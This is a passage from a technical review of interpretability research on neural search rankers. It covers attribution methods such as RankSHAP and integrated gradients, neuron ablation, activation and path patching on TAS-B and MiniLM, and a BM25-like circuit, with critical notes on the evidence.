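|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| BERT | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| T5 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.59 means the explanation put about 80% of document pairs in the right order. For lists of 100 passages, RankSHAP's τ for BERT fell to 0.39, or about 70% of pairs.

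RankLIME, introduced in *Rank-LIME*, fits a linear model to reproduce the ranker's ordering. The comparison with RankSHAP may understate how well RankLIME works, because it tested a version that changes one word at a time. In *Rank-LIME*, that version scored 0.41 for a BERT ranker, while the best version, which changes groups of words and uses a different loss function, scored 0.49. That is still below RankSHAP's 0.59, though the two studies used different samples of queries.

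Even BM25, which adds up a score for each word, reached only 0.63, probably because these explanations record only whether a word is present, while BM25 also depends on how often the word occurs and on the document's length. Part of the error for neural rankers probably has the same cause, and that part isn't evidence that their rules are more complicated than word weights.

The measure has another weakness, because a word can matter to a list by lowering a document's score. If "recipes" pushes a cookery page down the results for "heron diet", hiding the word would make the ranking worse, so list-level Shapley values give "recipes" credit. The fidelity test then adds this credit to the cookery page and moves it up.

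RankSHAP also came first in a study with 30 people. Each participant saw sets of five passages with bar charts of word attributions, put the passages in order and guessed the query. The τ between their order and the BERT ranker's was 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP, 0.47 with RankLIME and 0.43 with EXS. The gap of 0.04 between the two best methods is small for a study of this size. With random attributions, τ was still 0.23, presumably because people can partly judge which passages belong at the top without help. GPT-4 rated the similarity of the guessed queries to the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.69 for RankSHAP, 0.58 for RankingSHAP and 0.30 for random charts.

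Heuss and colleagues tested RankingSHAP on a ranker built from decision trees, using two collections in which 46 or 136 numerical features describe each pair of query and document. They did not test a text ranker or run a user study. They determined the "true" rank of each feature's importance with a more thorough calculation of the same τ-based Shapley values that RankingSHAP estimates. On the smaller collection, RankingSHAP placed the three most important features an average of 0.1 positions from their true rank, compared with 1.2 for the better version of RankLIME. This shows that RankingSHAP approximates those Shapley values well, but not that they are the right measure of a feature's importance.

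### From words to neurons

Integrated gradients can also divide a score among the units inside a network. The version that Vast and colleagues used in 2024 gives a neuron y the attribution

NIGʸ(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F / ∂y) · (∂y / ∂t) dt

The first factor is how sensitive the output is to the neuron at that point on the path from the baseline to the real text. The second is how fast the neuron's value is changing there. A neuron gets credit only where both are non-zero, so a neuron that changes only where the output is insensitive to it gets almost none.

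The researchers studied the large version of monoBERT, which has 24 layers, and counted every output of its linear transformations as a neuron. These outputs include the values that attention heads use to compare tokens and pass information between them. The researchers summed each neuron's attribution over all tokens, then averaged the sums over many examples from eight datasets. They computed separate averages for pairs that the model correctly classified as relevant and as non-relevant.

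The two sets of top neurons hardly overlapped. The researchers interpret the neurons that ranked near the top in every dataset as a core set for relevance. Many of the neurons with the most influence on "non-relevant" predictions were in the last two layers, where the model probably gathers its evidence in [CLS], and a smaller group was in layers 7 to 12. Within attention, the important neurons were mostly in the parts that carry information between tokens and seldom in the parts that decide which tokens attend to each other.

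To test whether these neurons affect rankings, the researchers set them to zero and had the model rerank passages. They used MS MARCO and LoTTE, a benchmark with questions from five other fields, including science and writing. As a control, they removed random neurons, matched in number and layer, and averaged the results of 50 trials. The table shows how much nDCG fell when they started from the top 1% of neurons.

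| Neurons removed | Loss on MS MARCO | Loss on LoTTE |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-relevant" neurons from MS MARCO | 52% | 48% |
| "Relevant" neurons from MS MARCO | 9% | 9% |
| "Non-relevant" neurons shared by the datasets | 12% | 9% |
| "Relevant" neurons shared by the datasets | 4% | 0% |
| Random neurons | 0% | −1% |

Removing only the top 0.1% of "non-relevant" neurons, roughly 200 of them, reduced nDCG by 43% on MS MARCO and 36% on LoTTE. Attribution evidently identified neurons that the ranking depends on, and neurons chosen on web queries mattered almost as much in other fields. The control is useful, but it didn't match neurons by how active they were, and setting a very active neuron to zero disturbs a network more than doing the same to a less active one.

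The "relevant" neurons shared by all eight datasets were the best candidates for a general relevance mechanism, but they made little difference. This may be partly because the shared set is smaller than the top 1% of neurons for any one dataset. Still, the weak effect means that a neuron's regular appearance near the top of attribution lists is poor evidence that ranking depends on it.

Vast and colleagues also proposed that monoBERT has extra neurons for unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar datasets shared more top neurons with each other than with MS MARCO, especially when the researchers left out two of them. The ablations don't support a special role for these neurons. Removing the "non-relevant" neurons that the unfamiliar datasets shared lowered performance by 10% on MS MARCO and 8% on LoTTE, but if the neurons had a special role, the drop should have been larger on LoTTE.

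In their 2026 study of three cross-encoders, Vast and colleagues counted only MLP neurons and attention weights, and they explained why a relevant passage scored higher than a non-relevant one instead of explaining each label separately. No layer stood out in any of the models, including the large monoBERT, and deeper layers tended to be slightly less important. The peaks found in 2024 may therefore be partly due to the earlier definition of a neuron or to the separate explanations. Vast and colleagues did not remove the neurons they identified in 2026, so their new results can't show which study better describes what the models use to rank passages.

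### Unnatural inputs and disagreeing methods

All these methods compare the real document with inputs unlike anything the ranker saw in training. Deleting a third of a passage's words leaves broken English, and the shuffling tests showed that neural rankers trained on ordinary text react to disrupted word order. A word may therefore get a large attribution partly because deleting it makes a sentence ungrammatical. RankLIME reduces the problem by changing word counts in ways that follow patterns in 1,000 training documents, which makes the counts more plausible but doesn't repair the grammar. Integrated gradients runs the ranker on mixtures of padding and word vectors that don't correspond to any text.

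Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. When Vast and colleagues repeated their 2024 experiments with a different baseline, the main conclusions held, but the peak in the middle layers grew, the peak in the last two shrank, and the largest ablation effects became weaker. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fernando and colleagues that applied DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, to neural rankers. For the same query, attributions from different baselines hardly correlated. The study also found that DeepSHAP's explanations of these rankers differed significantly from LIME's.

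Even if attribution methods agreed, they could still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested attributions for the internal features that GPT-2 Small, a language model, uses to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Shapley values, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then changed each feature's strength and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. In their main test, the correlation between the attributions and the size of this effect was 0.28 or less, and the attributions didn't reliably predict its direction.

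The methods also did poorly when something was missing from the text. When the researchers added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, attribution picked out the features that had changed with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the score was 0.52. None of these studies tested whether the same is true of rankers, but if it is, attribution would explain high ranks better than low ones, since documents often rank low because something is missing.

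### Tests of faithfulness can contradict each other

Researchers measure the fidelity of an attribution, also called faithfulness, in different ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures. Sufficiency checks how much the score falls if only the highlighted words remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness checks how much it falls if those words are deleted, and a large fall is good. Infidelity applies many small changes to the input and compares the change in score that the attributions predict with the real one:

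Infidelity = average of ( predicted change − actual change )²

They prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. To see how this can happen in search, suppose "heron" adds 2 points to a document's score, and "diet" and "food" each add 3 but add only 3 together. A document with all three words scores 5. One explanation highlights "diet" and another highlights "heron".

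| Highlighted word | Score with only this word | Fall (sufficiency) | Score without this word | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diet | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| heron | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Sufficiency ranks "diet" above "heron" because "diet" alone preserves more of the score. Comprehensiveness ranks "heron" higher because "food" can replace "diet" but no other word can replace "heron". Shapley values give "heron" 2 points and the other two words 1.5 each, the same order as comprehensiveness. Web pages often repeat an idea in several words, so such conflicts may be common in ranking.

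Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports faithfulness should justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. A site owner who wants to know whether a page would keep its rank without a certain word needs comprehensiveness. A search engine choosing a few words to show why it returned a page would find sufficiency more useful. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) found LIME and several Shapley methods about equally faithful in explaining which documents a language model used for its answer, but they might differ on another measure of faithfulness.

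### What attribution is good for

No attribution method covered here is clearly both fast and usable on closed models, although researchers often defend attribution on both grounds. LIME and Shapley methods need only a ranker's outputs, but RankSHAP's tests allowed 5,000 altered versions per ranking, or up to 50,000 scored passages for a list of ten. Gradient methods are much faster but need the model's weights. In 2024, Vast and colleagues used 100 steps along the path to get attributions for all of monoBERT's roughly 200,000 neurons at once, while removing the neurons one at a time would take about 200,000 runs for each passage.

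That speed makes attribution useful for choosing what to test by intervention. In the 2026 study, Vast and colleagues listed the ten attention heads with the highest attributions in MiniLM, a small cross-encoder. Lu and colleagues had already used path patching, a much slower method, to identify eight of those ten as heads that detect matches between query and document.

Attribution can also mislead about which parts carry relevance. In the two monoBERT models, it gave high importance to attention from [SEP] tokens to the query. But the later MLP neurons at [SEP] had little importance, and blocking attention suggested that these tokens carry little or no relevance information. The researchers think [SEP] mainly absorbs attention that would otherwise go to other tokens.

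## Which attention heads register repeated query words?

In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) intervened directly on attention heads instead of attributing a score to them. They adapted activation patching to search models and looked for the parts that raise a document's score when the document repeats a query word, as the axiom TFC1 requires.

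They studied TAS-B, a small bi-encoder with six layers of 12 heads each, which takes its document vector from [CLS]. A bi-encoder processes the document without the query, so its heads can detect that the document repeats a word but not whether the query contains it. The repetition then affects the score if a user searches for that word.

### Activation patching in three runs

The method needs two documents that differ only in how often they contain a query word. For the query "average snowfall nyc", Chen and colleagues start with the text "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." They add "snowfall" to the end to make the perturbed version, and the filler word "a" to make the baseline. The filler keeps the two versions equally long, so length can't explain a difference in score, and each token position in one version has a counterpart in the other.

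The model then runs three times:

1. In the baseline run, it processes the version with the filler, and the researchers record the score.
2. In the perturbed run, it processes the version with the extra "snowfall". The researchers record the score and save the model's internal values.
3. In the patched run, it processes the baseline version again, but the researchers replace one internal value, such as the output of a single head, with the saved one. The rest of the network runs as usual and produces a new score.

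They express the result as

patching effect = (patched score − baseline score) / (perturbed score − baseline score)

Suppose the baseline version scores 100, the perturbed version 104 and the patched run 103. The effect is (103 − 100) / (104 − 100) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully recovered the score of the document with the extra word. Patching one head changes the input of every later component, so a value can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and the values for different heads are not shares of a total.

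*How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to the method, warns that copying in one direction does not test the same thing as copying in the other. Chen and colleagues always copied from the run they expected to score higher into the other one. This tests whether a component is enough to raise the score, but not whether it is necessary.

### Choosing the queries

The researchers started with about 6,800 MS MARCO queries and the top 100 documents for each. They added a query word to every document, scored the documents again and kept the 100 queries whose documents' scores changed most on average. That left 10,000 query-document pairs, so patching each of this small model's 72 heads separately takes 720,000 runs.

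They selected queries this way because a random choice could pick an unimportant word. In "What is the acceptance rate at Wellesley?", an extra "Wellesley" should change the score much more than an extra "the". If the score hardly changes, a patch has nothing to recover. But because the results cover the queries where an added word has the most influence, they don't show how much these heads matter for a typical search.

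### Four heads in TAS-B

Chen and colleagues first patched the residual stream one token position at a time. In the early layers, the added word and any earlier occurrences of the same word had the largest effects. In the last two layers (4 and 5, counting from 0), the effect moved to [CLS].

Part of this result follows from the design of the experiment. At the network's input, the two versions of the text differ only at the added word, so patching any other position at that point can't change the score. After the last layer, only [CLS] affects the score. So in any model of this type, the information must travel from the added word to [CLS]. The experiment's new findings are which layer this happens in and that earlier occurrences of the word carry some of the information along the way.

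Patching whole attention layers or MLPs at single positions showed no clear effect, so the researchers patched individual heads instead. Four heads (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8) had large effects that recovered and even exceeded the higher score. To test whether the model depends on these heads, the researchers also ablated them in two ways, by setting their output to zero and by replacing it with its average over the documents for the same query. They report significant drops in performance.

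In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attends mainly to other occurrences of the same word. Chen and colleagues call these duplicate token heads and suggest that they may count how often a word occurs. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 don't attend to duplicates, and Chen and colleagues propose that they combine the count with other information from the document. These roles are a hypothesis, because the researchers did not test whether the later heads use the output of the earlier ones.

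The attention patterns also suggest that [SEP] absorbs spare attention, as it seems to in monoBERT. In the early layers, unimportant words attend heavily to it, while repeated query words do not.

### Does the first occurrence matter most?

When the researchers put the extra word at the beginning of the document instead of the end, the effect shifted entirely to the added word. They took this as a sign that TAS-B stores most of its information about a repeated word at the first occurrence. In five example queries, the score also fell as they moved the added word later in the document, possibly because the model's training documents began with titles, which tend to contain important words.

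However, in their attention data, the extra word and the earlier occurrences attend to each other when the extra word is at the end. The researchers therefore concluded that the information is spread over all the occurrences.

### The correction

Chen and colleagues later found a bug in the code that drew their charts and published a corrected version of the paper. The same four heads still stand out, but their effects are slightly smaller. According to the corrected text, information moves to [CLS] from both the added word and its earlier occurrences, with a full shift to the added word when it comes first.

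The correction weakened the contrast between early and middle heads. In the original version, patching the early heads only at duplicate words raised the score by more than 75%, while the middle heads recovered less than half of the difference through any single type of token. In the corrected version, each head behaves differently:

- Head 0.9 raises the score through the added word.
- Head 1.6 raises it through earlier occurrences of the word.
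- Head 2.3 lowers it when patched at those earlier occurrences.
- Head 3.8 raises it through both [CLS] and the earlier occurrences.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the patching results now separate the two groups less clearly. They still see the distinction in the attention patterns, which are weaker evidence.

### Two reproductions

*Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, by Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, repeated the earlier experiments. It used the original dataset because the earlier paper lacked the details needed to rebuild it. It found the same four heads when the extra word was at the end of the document. When the word was at the beginning, all heads had effects close to zero, and three of the four had the lowest values in the model.

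Van Marken and Petcu, in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found another error. The original paper described the baseline documents correctly, but its code put the filler word in the wrong place. With the filler correctly placed at the end, the added word became more important, its earlier occurrences became less important, and head 3.8 no longer stood out. Savolainen and colleagues may have repeated the error, since they used the original data.

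| Test on TAS-B | Source | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Word added at the end | Chen and colleagues | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 raise the score |
| Word added at the end | Savolainen and colleagues | the same four raise it |
| Word added at the end, filler corrected | Van Marken and Petcu | 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 raise it |
| Word added at the beginning | Savolainen and colleagues | none raise it much, and three of the four have the lowest values |
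| Word added at the beginning, filler corrected | Van Marken and Petcu | 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 lower it |
| Word added at the end, Spanish or Chinese | Savolainen and colleagues | none |

All of these results are for documents near the top of the ranking. Heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 evidently react to repetition, but how their reaction affects the score depends on the position of the repeated word. The change of sign is hard to reconcile with the idea that these heads simply count words, because a counter should respond in the same way wherever the extra copy is.

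### Why the heads appear only in some tests

Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, replacing every occurrence of a query word with a filler. Much of the score returned when they patched the word's original positions, but no important heads appeared. Van Marken and Petcu found a likely reason. The replacement had changed only 1,029 documents, about 10% of the total, because the others didn't contain the word. The other pairs were identical, so there was no difference to recover and the formula divides by zero or a tiny number. Van Marken and Petcu judged the test unreliable and left it out. The failure to find important heads is therefore weak evidence against the mechanism.

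The four heads had a large effect only on the top 10% of documents for each query and almost none on the bottom 10%. Chen and colleagues concluded that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance and can't signal it alone. But the network processes each document without the query, so it has no information about how relevant the document is. A simpler explanation may be that low-ranked documents often didn't already contain the word the researchers added. Every document contains at least one query word, but not necessarily that one. Adding "snowfall" to a page that never mentions it creates no duplicate for a duplicate token head to detect. Comparing documents at the same rank that did and didn't already contain the added word would separate the two explanations.

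Like attribution, patching has the weakness of using unnatural texts, such as one with a stray "snowfall" at the end. Chen and colleagues say that inserting words in a more natural context made no significant difference, but they checked this only qualitatively.

The formula can also mislead when the model doesn't follow the axiom. If an added word lowers the score from 100 to 99 and a patch raises it to 101, the effect is 1 divided by −1, or −1, so a head that raised the score appears to have lowered it. If the added word raises the score only from 100 to 100.1, a patch that reaches 100.5 gets a value of 5. Savolainen and colleagues found mixed signs in their own tests and called for a more adaptive measure. In 2025, Polyakov and colleagues proposed one that gives less weight to pairs with very small differences.

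### Other languages and document length

For Spanish and Chinese, Savolainen and colleagues used mMARCO, a multilingual version of MS MARCO. The effect again moved from the added word to [CLS], and it was slightly weaker in Spanish. They interpret this as evidence that the model stores term frequency in the same places across languages, but the experiment's design largely guarantees this movement. The design does not guarantee that the attention heads will show the effect, and those heads were missing in both languages. The researchers suggest that TAS-B never developed clear attention patterns for Spanish or Chinese because it learned from English text.

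They also looked for information about document length, using the axiom LNC1, which says that adding words that aren't in the query should not raise a document's score. Adding a single irrelevant word didn't consistently lower TAS-B's scores, so they doubled each document's length by adding copies of "guantanamo", a word that appears in none of the queries or documents, and used padding tokens in the baseline version.

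Only patches at [CLS] in the later layers had an effect, which is again expected from the design. When the extra words were at the end, nearly all heads had a mildly positive effect. When they were at the beginning, two heads stood out as positive and two as negative, though much less than the heads for repeated words. The test also can't separate length from content, because a document in which half the words are "guantanamo" is both longer and partly about something else, and either change could lower the score.

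### Repeating a word many times

Van Marken and Petcu extended the method to saturation (TFC2), the rule that each additional occurrence of a word should add less to the score. They appended a query word K times to the baseline document and K + 1 times to the perturbed one, for K from 1 to 10.

The additional copy lowered the score in about 8% of pairs at K = 1 and 39% at K = 10. BM25 would raise the score for an extra copy of a reasonably rare word, so TAS-B differs from keyword search here. The model may be reacting to unusual text, since ordinary pages don't end with the same word repeated eleven times.

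The researchers removed these pairs before they patched the heads. In the remaining pairs, heads 0.9 and 1.6 mostly raised the score, while 1.0 and 1.9 strongly lowered it. In top-ranked documents, these effects grew stronger with K up to 5, and logarithmic curves fitted the averages well, with an R² of 0.92 for the first two heads and 0.98 for the other two. Van Marken and Petcu interpret the flattening curves as evidence that the heads implement saturation.

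That conclusion is weaker than the fit suggests. Each curve has two adjustable numbers and only five points. More importantly, the patching effect is measured relative to the score difference between two documents, which shrinks as K rises. Saturation concerns how many points a head adds to the score, and we can't tell that from how the patching effect changes with K. The token results support the conclusion more directly. As copies accumulated, the added word lost its positive effect, and beyond K = 5 only the other query words in the document helped to recover the score.

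### Other rankers

Vast and colleagues say researchers have overlooked whether such findings hold for other models and datasets. The *MechIR* software by Parry and colleagues makes this easier to study, because researchers can define their own changes to documents and test them on many rankers.

In a demonstration, its developers sampled 1,000 texts from the TREC 2019 and 2020 collections and added either a random query word or the query's rarest word. Several of the cross-encoder's attention heads responded consistently, mostly in the last layers. Some heads in the middle layers also responded, particularly to rare words. The effects were slightly larger for more important words.

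In the bi-encoder, the effects were spread out, and no single head responded strongly. Some later heads responded to any query word and others to rare ones, while the early layers often lowered the score. The researchers call their analysis preliminary and find the spread-out pattern unsurprising in a design where query and document tokens never interact. In the TAS-B studies, by contrast, a few early and middle heads dominated. The choice of queries may explain some of the difference, because Chen and colleagues kept only the 100 queries most sensitive to an added word.

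In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) patched five bi-encoders, including TAS-B. They changed single gendered words, which a later section covers, but their results also bear on word matching. The important heads were all in the last two layers (4.1, 4.5, 4.10, 5.3 and 5.11). These heads attended more to query words in relevant documents than in non-relevant ones, and the researchers conclude that the heads combine several kinds of information, including matches. In one model, MiniLM, the effects were weaker and spread over more heads.

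None of the five heads is among those identified in 2024, but the results are compatible. The 2026 study used path patching to find heads that act directly on the final vectors, which favours late layers. The earlier method also counts effects that reach the score through other components. The evidence that the late heads handle matching is mostly correlational, since it comes from attention patterns and individual cases where ablating the heads failed to close a gap in score.

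### Patching one head at a time

Patching heads 0.9 and 1.6 separately can't establish whether they pass a word count to later heads, because that claim is about how heads work together. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain this limit. Suppose patching head 2.3 raises a score by 0.5. That number measures the head's effect while all earlier heads behave normally. If head 0.9 changes, the effect of head 2.3 might stay at 0.5 or disappear, and measurements of each head alone can be consistent with both possibilities.

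The researchers proved that, in simplified networks, patching one component at a time can miss some interactions completely. They also examined 185 pairs of attention layers in runs of three language models. In 171 of these pairs, the interaction they predicted was more than ten times as visible when they patched both layers together.

The problem may be small in practice. Kadu and colleagues changed an earlier head in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small and remeasured the effect of a later head, which typically changed by only 2.62%. They describe this result as exploratory, and GPT-2 small is a language model that completes sentences, not a ranker. As next steps for TAS-B, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff proposed patching several heads at once and tracing the direct routes between them. Lu and colleagues later traced such routes in a cross-encoder.

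## Does a cross-encoder compute a form of BM25?

The patching studies of TAS-B found heads that react to repeated words but didn't trace where those heads send their output. Lu and colleagues traced a full route from input to score in a cross-encoder. They concluded that the model computes relevance much as BM25 does, except that words of similar meaning also count as matches. The model, ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2 (MiniLM), is a BERT-style reranker with 33 million weights and 12 layers of 12 heads each.

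### Path patching

Activation patching measures everything that follows from changing a component. If patching an early head raises the score by 3 points, the head may have acted on the score directly or through any number of later heads. Path patching isolates one direct connection between two components, a sender and a receiver. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the baseline text and save its internal values.
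2. Run it on the perturbed text, which contains one more matching word, and save the values again.
3. Run it on the baseline text, but give the sender its value from the second run. Hold everything else at its baseline value except the receiver, and save the receiver's new value.
4. Run it on the baseline text once more with the receiver's new value in place, and measure how far the score moves.

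In the third run, nothing between the sender and the receiver can change, so any change in the receiver comes directly from the sender. If ordinary patching of head 4.9 raises the score by 3 points, and path patching from 4.9 to 10.1 raises it by 1, then most of the head's effect depends on other routes.

Researchers apply the method backwards, starting with the final score as the receiver and looking for heads that affect it directly. Those heads become the next receivers, and the search continues until it reaches the embeddings.

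Lu and colleagues started from the 10,000 query-document pairs of the TAS-B study and perturbed the documents by appending either a query word, as in the axiom TFC1, or a word of similar meaning, as in STMC1. They chose the similar words from 20 suggestions by GPT-4o. "Similar" includes related words as well as synonyms; in their example, the query word is "Quebec" and the similar word is "Toronto".

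### One query, step by step

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. This one consists of the embedding matrix and 19 of the model's 144 heads. Lu and colleagues illustrate it with the query "Where is Wellesley" and the document "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts."

1. Each token starts with its row of the embedding matrix, which contains information about how rare the word is.
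2. In 13 matching heads, query tokens attend to similar document tokens. Five of these heads are in layers 0 to 4 (0.8, 1.7, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.9), four in layers 5 and 6 (5.7, 5.9, 6.3 and 6.5) and four in layers 7 and 8 (7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.8). "Wellesley" attends strongly to "Wellesley" and weakly to "college". The sum of a query token's attention to all document tokens is its matching score, which serves as a soft term frequency.
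3. In heads 8.10 and 9.11, all query tokens attend mainly to the one or two rarest words of the query. "Where" and "is" thereby take on part of the signal from "Wellesley".
4. In heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10, [CLS] attends to the query tokens and collects their signals. According to Lu and colleagues, 10.1 concentrates on the rarest words, 10.4 and 10.7 on fairly rare ones, and 10.10 on common ones.
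5. A small classifier turns the final vector of [CLS] into the relevance score.

Step 4 most closely resembles BM25. An attention head multiplies the information at each token by the attention the token receives, then adds up the results. If the attention reflects a word's rarity and the information is its matching score, the head computes the sum of each word's rarity times its matching score. The table shows this for one matching head, using the paper's illustrative numbers.

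| Query token | Rarity | Matching score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| where | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| is | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Wellesley | 0.69 | 1.3 | 0.90 |

"Wellesley" accounts for about 95% of the total. A real matching score from a single head couldn't reach 1.3, because a token's attention always adds up to 1.

### Evidence for the heads

The same four heads in layer 10 had the largest direct effects on the score, whether the added word matched a query word exactly or was only similar to one. Across all heads, the effects of the two kinds of word correlated at 0.99, although exact matches changed the score more. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model treats exact and similar matches alike.

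The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The score depends only on [CLS], so the heads that deliver information to [CLS] would probably stand out whatever kind of evidence the added word provided. A better test is whether the upstream heads that detect the match are also the same. The correlation for those heads was 0.83, which is still high.

Attention between query and document tokens correlated with the similarity of the tokens' vectors at 0.500 in the matching heads and 0.132 in other heads. Lu and colleagues also ablated all 13 matching heads by replacing their outputs with averages. The mean score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.146 to −4.394, which corresponds to a drop in the predicted probability of relevance from about 99% to 1%. The mean for documents with an added similar word fell from −1.998 to −4.611, so the two groups scored almost alike after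 the ablation.

A drop this large is strong evidence that the scores depend on these heads. But the paper reports no comparison with 13 other heads, so part of the drop could come from disturbing so much of the network at once. It also reports average scores, not rankings, and the rankings would stay the same if every document's score fell by the same amount.

Eight of the ten heads that Vast and colleagues rated most important in MiniLM are matching heads. None of the circuit's six later heads is in the top ten, so the attribution results support only the matching stage.

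The evidence for a division of labour among the last four heads comes from their attention patterns. In a February 2025 version of the paper, Lu and colleagues give the correlation between a query word's IDF and the attention it receives from [CLS] as 0.88 for head 10.1, 0.80 for 10.7, 0.78 for 10.4 and 0.21 for 10.10. A head that concentrated on common words should have a negative correlation, so 10.10 seems to have little preference for either common or rare words.

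### Saturation and document length

BM25 adds less to a document's score for each further occurrence of a query word. To test whether the matching heads do the same, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o write short texts that referred to the query word only by a pronoun, such as "It is in Canada. It is fun." They then replaced the pronouns with the word, one sentence at a time. In most matching heads, attention to the word rose sharply with the first occurrence and only slightly after that. A patching test showed that the heads' output kept growing with more copies, so the heads do more than signal that the word is present.

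However, the arithmetic of attention makes this kind of saturation almost inevitable. A head gives each token a raw weight and divides by the total, so that the attention adds up to 1. If each copy of a word has the raw weight m, and all other tokens together have W, then n copies receive

n · m / (n · m + W) = n / (n + c), with c = W / m

Apart from a constant factor, this is BM25's saturation formula. With c = 1.2, one copy receives 0.45 of the attention, two together receive 0.63 and three receive 0.71. Any head that matches words would behave roughly like this, whether or not the model had learned anything about search, so the heads' saturation is little evidence that training taught the model BM25's rule.

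The same formula predicts that attention to a matching word should fall as irrelevant text is added to a document, because that text adds to W and so raises c. BM25 similarly gives less weight to matches in long documents. Lu and colleagues tested this by appending up to five irrelevant sentences, but their reports of the result conflict. According to the main text of the published paper, attention falls as irrelevant text is added. In the appendix, they report that attention rises for both matching and non-matching tokens, while the relevance score falls. They also describe a rise in the February version.

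The two more detailed descriptions agree, so Lu and colleagues probably did measure a rise. If so, the matching heads don't discount long documents as BM25 does. The model's scores do fall as documents get longer, and Lu and colleagues suggest that later parts of the network separate the effect of length from the effect of matches, though they haven't traced how.

### Word rarity in the embedding matrix

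Earlier probes had shown that IDF is easy to read from BERT's embedding matrix, but not that a ranker uses it. Lu and colleagues located the information with singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a large table as a sum of simple ones:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here W is the embedding matrix, which has 30,522 rows, one for each token, and 384 columns. Each simple table is built from a list u, with one number per token, and a list v, with one number per column. The value in each cell is the token's number times the column's number times σ, the singular value, which measures how much that table contributes. The tables are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest.

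Suppose a tiny embedding matrix has the rows (4, 2) for "the", (2, 1) for "diet" and (0.4, 0.2) for "heron". Every row is a multiple of (2, 1), so one simple table reproduces the whole matrix, and a single number describes each word (2 for "the", 1 for "diet" and 0.2 for "heron"). Reproducing a real embedding matrix takes many simple tables added together, but the first captures more of the matrix than any other.

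In MiniLM, the first list of token numbers, which Lu and colleagues call U₀, had a correlation of −0.71 with IDF in MS MARCO, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The numbers run roughly from common words at one end to rare words at the other. The minus sign doesn't matter, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the table unchanged.

The researchers tested whether the model uses these numbers by changing them. For the query "computer science department number", they made one document that repeats "computer" and another that repeats "science". Then they edited only the number for "computer" in U₀ and rebuilt the embedding matrix. Making "computer" appear rarer raised the score of the "computer" document more than that of the "science" document, and making it appear more common had the opposite effect. The trend reversed slightly at some edit strengths.

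The edit also changed the attention from [CLS] to the word in head 10.1, which varied along with the score. This fits the proposed circuit, in which rarity controls how much of a word's matching score the late heads collect. But the edit changes the word's vector in both the query and the document, so it could also strengthen the match between them. Repeating the edit while holding the attention of head 10.1 fixed would show how much of the effect passes through that head.

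Lu and colleagues checked whether the matching heads already include rarity. The heads' matching scores had an average correlation of only 0.143 with U₀, so the two signals seem largely separate. Where a late head attends depends on how a vector from the receiving token, here [CLS], compares with a vector from each token it could attend to. In a second check, Lu and colleagues patched the matching heads into only the [CLS] vector, and the score hardly changed. But the rarity of "Wellesley" is more likely to be in the vector from "Wellesley" itself.

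### Rebuilding the score

If the circuit explains the model, its parts should be enough to predict the model's scores. Lu and colleagues fitted a linear regression with this form:

score ≈ Σᵢ [ aᵢ · rᵢ + bᵢ · Mᵢ + cᵢ · rᵢ · Mᵢ ]

Here rᵢ is the rarity of the i-th query token according to U₀ (with the sign reversed), and Mᵢ is the token's total matching score, a weighted sum over the 13 heads. The product rᵢ · Mᵢ corresponds to IDF times term frequency. The regression fits all the weights to the cross-encoder's scores.

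On queries of up to five tokens, the regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.8157 with the cross-encoder's scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25 with its two constants tuned. Squaring these correlations shows that the regression accounts for about 67% of the variance in the cross-encoder's scores and BM25 for about 18%.

The comparison favours the regression because it has far more adjustable weights than BM25, perhaps as many as 135 for a five-token query if each head has its own weight for each token position. Its inputs also come from inside the network, many of them computed only a few layers before the score, whereas BM25 uses only the words. A fairer baseline would fit the same number of weights to values from 13 other attention heads, to test whether the matching heads predict the score better.

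The data may also inflate the correlation. The 10,000 pairs come from only 100 queries, which Chen and colleagues had selected for their sensitivity to added words. If documents for the same query were in both the training and test data, the regression could learn how high that query's scores usually are. This would raise the correlation without helping to rank that query's documents.

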